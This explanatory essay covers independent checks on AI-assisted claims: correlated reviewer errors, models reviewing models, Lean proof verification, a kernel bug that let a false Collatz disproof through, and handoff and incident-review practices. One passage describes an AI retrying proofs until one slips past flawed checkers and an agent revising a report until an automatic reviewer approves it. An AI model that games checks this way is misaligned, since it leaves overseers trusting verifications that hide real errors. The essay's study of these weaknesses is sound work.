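Members begin the meeting by sharing facts that only one of them knew, and state their preferences later. The committee choosing an airline pilot needed this step to discover Gamma's strengths. When the analyst mentions the missing scores, the fieldworker explains why those schools stopped. Neither fact was alarming alone, but together they mean that the six-point gain leaves out the schools where the app did worst. The junior speaks before the leader and raises the problem with the test in person. If nobody had a doubt, the team would ask the model for the strongest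 objection and see whether any member found it convincing.

For each objection, the team either changes the sentence or writes down the evidence for keeping it. This step is meant to help groups like those that heard enough about Eldoron to choose it but still chose Myloria. Each member then privately writes down which version they would sign, so that the team doesn't assume a colleague who has stopped arguing is convinced.

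They settle on a narrower claim: "In the eight schools that kept using the app, pupils gained four points more than pupils in the comparison schools, on a test that included some words from the app." If the junior still thinks this is too strong, the team keeps the objection with the draft, under the junior's name if the junior agrees, so that anyone can later find out who saw the problem.

The whole process might take five people an hour for one sentence. That is reasonable for the main claim of a paper but not for every line. The process also can't expose a mistake that everyone shares. If someone had loaded the wrong year's scores into the results table, all five notes and the model's draft would have relied on the same wrong numbers.

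## Which outside checks catch errors that nobody owns?

An independent check is a test of a claim by someone or something that did not help produce it and does not rely on the same sources of error. It works even if nobody had the job of preventing the mistake. If the reading-app team had loaded the wrong year's scores, another hour of discussion would not have helped, but someone with no connection to the team could find the mistake in a few minutes by comparing the results table with the schools' own files. An outsider who only reread the results table would not be checking independently and would probably miss the mistake too.

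Machine-checked proof, in which a program verifies every step of a mathematical argument, is the strongest independent check now in use. It can't verify the claims in a grant application or a medical study. The best designs for checking such claims come from aviation, medicine and engineering, but there is little evidence so far about how well they work with AI.

### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

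Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a company's reports. If one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, both miss a given error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But reviewers often have correlated errors, which means that they tend to go wrong on the same items. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of errors that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16ρ

where 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8. With ρ = 0 this gives 4%. With ρ = 1 it gives 20%, because the reviewers miss exactly the same errors and one of them is superfluous. With ρ = 0.5 it gives 12%. Out of 100 errors, one reviewer misses 20, and the other then catches only eight of those, compared with 16 if the misses were independent.

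A less skilled reviewer can be more useful than a better one if their misses are independent of the existing reviewer's. If the existing reviewer misses 20% of errors, adding someone who independently misses 40% reduces the share that gets through to 8%.

Reviewers can miss the same errors because they share training or sources, but also because some errors are harder to see. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each of two reviewers catches every obvious error but misses 40% of the subtle ones. Each then misses 20% of all errors. Even if they share no training or sources and miss subtle errors independently, both miss 16% of the subtle errors, or 8% of all errors. That is twice the 4% we would get by multiplying 20% by 20%.

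An organisation can measure this by planting known errors in its documents and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

### Can one model review another?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. On a public leaderboard that tested 71 models with multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

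Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for which company had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information connects the two.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably fool people too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounted for each model's tendency to favour certain options. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 still shared wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often than this tendency would explain. The difference was not significant for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, but that comparison had only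 12 questions. The models assigned high confidence to these shared errors, so a reviewer who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed them.

A model that reviews another model's answer by working out its own and comparing the two will pass a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the reviewing model also gets 12 of those 20 wrong, as it would if the correlation between their errors were ρ = 0.5. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, about seven of the 20 errors pass. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers matched a third of the time, only about one error would pass.

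This kind of review still flags 13 errors out of 20, so it is worth having. An AI reviewer's scores are less trustworthy. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, particularly models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong when they had the answer wrong themselves. A company that uses last year's model to test this year's may therefore underestimate the improvement.

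Adding models may help less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of the applicants rejected everywhere were surely unsuitable, but anyone whom one model wrongly rejected had a much smaller chance with the others than the number of employers would suggest.

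Widespread agreement among models occasionally reveals an error in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. For six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct.

The information a reviewing model has access to probably matters more than which company made it. If the charity had asked a rival chatbot to review its paragraph about sleep using only the project worker's notes, that chatbot could not have discovered the missing comparison group, but the original chatbot could have found it in the survey file.

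### Judging a research proposal

Much reviewing requires judgement, such as deciding whether a research plan is worth pursuing, rather than comparison of multiple-choice answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced safety researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both were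 among the best models at other kinds of work. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

The test has only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to rank the models reliably. It also doesn't show which proposals would have led to good research, because it treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers. A commenter on the *TASTE* post at LessWrong, a discussion forum, doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs that addressed different questions. When two proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

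The researchers themselves agreed only 53% of the time before their discussions. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on the judgements they felt confident about. Baig and colleagues compared each person's scores with those of researchers from a different discussion, so the rise isn't simply due to partners persuading each other. The researchers had disagreed earlier partly because people had misread a proposal. A single expert's first impression is therefore also a fairly weak check, but a safety team would probably do worse if it replaced its expert reviewers with one of these models.

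### What the Lean checker verifies

In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by basic rules of logic. Computers usually check these proofs because there are so many steps. Lean is the most popular system among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A program called the kernel checks each step of a theorem's proof written in Lean's language. The result doesn't depend on how well the proof reads, how eminent its author is or how many models agree with it.

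Formal proofs can now be written much faster. Hales recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

Proofs without such a check can fail because of ordinary mistakes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other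 two relied on the same faulty construction. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but none of these three did. The kernel would almost certainly have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

A paper that comes with code isn't necessarily correct. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, points out that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. Still, reading "comes with Lean code" as "checked" is much the same mistake as misreading "open" in the Erdős episode.

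The post sets out four questions to ask before trusting such code. The Lean community answered all of them for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof has 17 million lines, more than anyone could read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

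| Question | How the community answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it |

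### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project gives the example of a short definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this particular mistake because nobody could prove the statement.

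A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tries to state that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly adds the condition that the number is less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of what looks like a famous unsolved problem.

Mathematicians can easily spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thinks the best evidence so far that the statement is the right one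 is that Axiom could prove it.

A model that writes both the paper and the code can also make the same mistake in both. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the same model found the arguments, helped people write them up and translated them into Lean. If the model had misunderstood a problem, the paper and the code might have matched but stated the wrong theorem. A mathematician who had not read the paper could reduce this risk by translating the formal statement back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the announcement.

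A small audit suggests that overclaims in the text around a proof may be more common than errors in the proof itself. The unsigned website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files it had published. Six checkers accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

### A false proof that fooled two checkers

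The checkers can also have bugs. The Collatz conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has found an exception. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that passed Lean's kernel. It also passed nanoda, a separate checker written by another programmer in a different language.

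The disproof was false. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel lacked a necessary check, and that a week-old version of the checker nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same proof through. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its code was translated from the kernel.

Lawrence Paulson, who created a rival system called Isabelle, took this as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a system's own kernel had missed. He compared storing all the data these checkers need to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura described such cases in his account. An OpenAI researcher had since used a cybersecurity AI to search the kernel for more mistakes,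 and nanoda caught every one the AI found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from anyone's published proof, but they show that a second checker can help.

Multiplying the miss rates of two checkers assumes that errors arise by chance. An AI that keeps trying proofs until one passes may find the rare case that both checkers miss, even if their bugs are unrelated. Kumar believed it was a coincidence that the disproof appeared so soon after someone had reported nanoda's bug, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report. The same problem can affect ordinary writing, because if an agent revises a report until an automatic reviewer approves it, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the reviewer can't detect.

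Lean's developers responded by making their checkers less alike. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that Claude wrote under close human supervision, along with a proof that its rules can't lead to a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. A fault in the software that runs this checker could still cause errors, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language that is unlikely to have the same fault.

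### Credit and importance

A valid proof may still use other people's ideas without credit. Vidmar (2026), in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, reports that Lean had certified every logical step in OpenAI's ten solutions from August, but two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in them. In June, mathematicians had warned in the Leiden Declaration that AI companies threaten the integrity of proof and attribution. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

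Lean also can't establish whether a theorem is new or whether it matters to anyone. The mistake over Problem 333 was about novelty. People who know the field have to judge both, and finding enough of them for a batch of 722 papers may take much longer than running the checker.

### Checks for claims that no program can prove

Most claims that people write with AI have no formal proof, but four designs from other fields can provide an independent check, or at least show that nobody has done one.

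| Design | Where it comes from | Experience with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A record that links each claim to its source and its checker | Engineering, where teams trace each requirement to a test | Mathematicians used one for the Riemann proof |
| Working out the claim again without seeing it | Medicine, where two radiologists may read the same scan separately | One trial shows why the second opinion should be blind, but did not test the whole method |
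| A named owner for each handoff and for the final wording | Aviation and hospital shift changes | Gaube and colleagues propose explicit roles but have not tested them in a trial |
| An incident review that looks for missing controls | Safety engineering | Lean's developers held a similar review after the Collatz disproof |

No controlled trial seems to have tested any of these checks on the reports and applications people now write with chatbots, so the case for them rests mainly on how errors arise and on results from other settings.

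A claim record lists the source of each important claim, who checked it, what they compared it with and what remains unchecked. For the charity, an entry might give the exact sentence ("26 of the 40 people who finished the course said they slept better"), the column of the survey file that contains the answers, the data officer's name and a note that there was no comparison group. The source has to be specific. In the audit of papers by AI research agents, most unsupported numbers did appear in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment or measure, so naming only the folder would not have exposed the errors.

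A check also applies only to the wording that the checker saw. If someone later changes "said they slept better" to "slept better", the entry no longer matches the text and somebody has to check it again. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) solves the equivalent problem with digital fingerprints, which change if anyone alters a file. Sutherland's public table lists each check on the proof with its result, and on the day of the release marked two as still in progress. Sutherland ran the checks with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the proof also came from work with Claude. This would be a concern if Claude had judged the proof, but the checking programs give the same result whoever runs them, and many other people ran them too.

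In blind re-derivation, someone receives the evidence and the question but not the draft, writes the strongest claim they think the evidence supports, and then compares it with the draft. Given only the survey file, they would be unlikely to conclude that the course improves sleep. A person who sees the draft first tends to look for reasons to accept it, and models are also easily influenced. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's suggestions far more often when the AI had seen them. Blind re-derivation catches conclusions that go beyond the evidence but misses faults in the evidence itself, because both people use the same file.

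Hospitals often ask two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient. A 2020 review by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that this prevents more errors than a single check. The second check may add little when one nurse watches the other do the calculation instead of working it out independently.

### An owner for each handoff

Pilots avoid confusion about who is flying by saying "you have control" and "I have control" when they hand over the controls. The receiving pilot has to accept the task aloud, so neither can assume that the other is flying. Written work rarely includes such an explicit handover. In *Lacey*, one law firm sent an outline to another, and each assumed that the other would check the citations.

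A similar rule for written work would name the person who checks what comes out of a handoff against what went in. If a handoff between two people goes through a model, one of them has to be responsible for this check, most naturally whoever passes on the model's output. The charity's project worker would compare the chatbot's paragraph with the survey before sending it on. Another person would be responsible for the final wording and would compare it with the original evidence rather than the previous draft, because a series of small, acceptable changes can add up to an overclaim.

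The best evidence for structured handoffs comes from hospitals. In a 2014 study of nine children's hospitals by Amy Starmer and colleagues, doctors adopted a set format for handing over patients at the end of a shift, which ended with the receiving doctor summarising what they had heard. Medical errors fell by 23%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. We also can't assume that the summary step would work with a chatbot, because a chatbot can summarise notes very well even when the notes leave out the important fact.

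Gaube and colleagues offer a template for organisations to record who oversees an AI system, what they monitor and how they can intervene. Filling it in may be useful in itself, because an empty box shows that nobody has that task.

### Reviewing an error without looking for a culprit

When an error does get through, reviewers usually ask who made it. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who investigated the Therac-25 overdoses with Clark Turner, instead treats safety as a matter of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). People, machines and procedures are supposed to keep an organisation within limits it must not cross. An accident means that these controls were missing or inadequate, even if every part worked as designed.

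A review of this kind starts with the limit the organisation crossed. For the charity, this might be that no application may claim more than the survey supports. The reviewers then list everything that should have enforced the limit. They ask what each person knew and could have done, and why that person's actions seemed reasonable at the time. They also examine earlier decisions about deadlines, staffing and software.

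A review that stopped at the project worker's notes would recommend more careful notes. A review using Leveson's method would also find that the notes template had no space for numbers, the chatbot had no access to the survey, the data officer had no deputy, and the charity could submit an application without the officer's approval. Any of these is easier to fix than a busy person's lapses in attention. Qantas added a missing control of this sort after its 2014 tail strike, when it introduced a check of the weight against the final load sheet.

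De Moura's postmortem on the Collatz disproof follows a similar pattern. He says little about Kumar and includes a section on why nanoda did not catch the error. Lean's developers added the missing check and new tests, and made sure a public checking service always uses the latest version of nanoda. They rejected a proposal to restrict the advanced features that made the false proof possible. They thought the kernel had to reject bad proofs by itself, because an attacker could get around any restriction on how people write them. Telling a chatbot not to exaggerate has the same weakness, because it controls the part of the system that nobody should have to trust.

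Such reviews take time. Studies of Leveson's method mostly measure how many causes it finds, which doesn't show whether it prevents more accidents.

### Cost, misplaced trust and powerless owners

All these checks take time or equipment. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the author access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outside check is less independent if only the producer has the equipment to run it, although for the Riemann proof other people supplied the machines. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports formal proof but warns that a rush to formalise everything would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

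For ordinary claims, the only practical option is to check a selection. A report with 60 factual claims would take ten hours to check at ten minutes each, but the five that readers are most likely to act on would take 50 minutes. The checker can record that nobody checked the other 55.

Adding checks can also weaken each one. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 20% of errors. With a second reviewer, each might rely on the other and miss 45%. Even if their misses are independent, about 20% of errors still get past both, so the organisation pays for two reviews and catches no more errors than before. It can reduce this risk by giving the reviewers different jobs. One might compare every number with the data while the other, who has not seen the first review, compares the conclusion with the study's design. The organisation could then plant errors to check whether either reviewer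 has stopped looking.

Naming an owner takes almost no effort, so an organisation may do that and little else. An owner who can't see the evidence or delay publication is in the same position as a reviewer in name only. The Xena Project's author was in a much stronger position. Anthropic wanted an outside opinion on the Fermat proof, and the author refused to say anything before seeing the code compile, so Anthropic found a bigger computer to compile it. An employee who made the same demand the evening before a launch might have been refused.
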